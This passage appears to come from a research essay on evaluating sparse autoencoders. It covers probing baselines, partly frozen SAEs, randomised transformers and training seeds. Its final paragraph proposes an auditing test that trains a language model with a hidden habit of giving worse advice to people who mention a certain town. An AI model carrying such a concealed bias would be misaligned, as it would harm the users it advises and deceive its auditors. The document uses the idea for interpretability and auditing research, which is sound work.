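In sparse probing, all the SAEs in SAEBench clearly beat one baseline, which picks k of the language model's own activation values instead of k latents. The baseline scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. This result shows that SAEs concentrate concepts into fewer variables than the language model does, as their training encourages, but not that the learned dictionary is the best way to detect a concept. Karvonen and colleagues report that other methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks, which they retain to keep the benchmark varied.

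A harder comparison is with an SAE that hasn't fully learned its dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) creates such baselines by freezing either the encoder or the decoder at random values. These baselines were only 3–8% behind fully trained SAEs at probing with the top five latents, and modestly worse at preserving the language model's predictions. A third version, whose decoder could move slightly from its random starting point, preserved those predictions as well as the trained ReLU SAEs did, and sometimes better.

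A random ranking of features ignores the labels, but in this control the labels still pick the best latents from a partly random dictionary. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good latent by chance. If one random latent in 10,000 separated nurses from other people well, a dictionary of 65,000 random latents would have over a 99% chance of containing at least one that did, compared with 33% for a dictionary of 4,000. The partly frozen SAEs also receive activations in which the language model has already encoded the concepts. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are meaningful, although the partly frozen SAEs' good scores don't prove that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

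One can also randomise the language model, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Most language models are transformers, and a transformer with random weights has not learned any concepts. If its latents look interpretable, they may be picking up patterns in the text itself.

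Researchers should also repeat the SAE training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Repeating only the final classifier's training would miss this variation.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

One can reasonably object to judging SAEs by probing at all, because anyone with labels for a concept can train a classifier directly on the activations and doesn't need an SAE. SAEs are attractive because they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, and a benchmark of known concepts can't measure that. Karvonen and colleagues accept part of this argument. Their labelled tasks cover only a small fraction of the latents in each SAE, and they acknowledge that their measures may miss insights researchers gain by examining latents by hand.

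The objection means a poor probing score counts less against SAEs, but it isn't evidence that they are good at discovery. Someone browsing 65,000 latents will probably find some that look meaningful, and the results with partly frozen SAEs suggest that random directions could supply some of them.

Researchers could test discovery separately by training a language model to have an unusual habit, such as giving worse advice to people who mention a certain town, without telling the investigators what it is. One group would search for the habit using a trained SAE, another using a partly frozen one, and a third using only the model's answers. Each group's score would be the share of its investigators who found the habit within a fixed time. This test would require human investigators, but they would not have to provide labels, and the researchers would not have to choose k.
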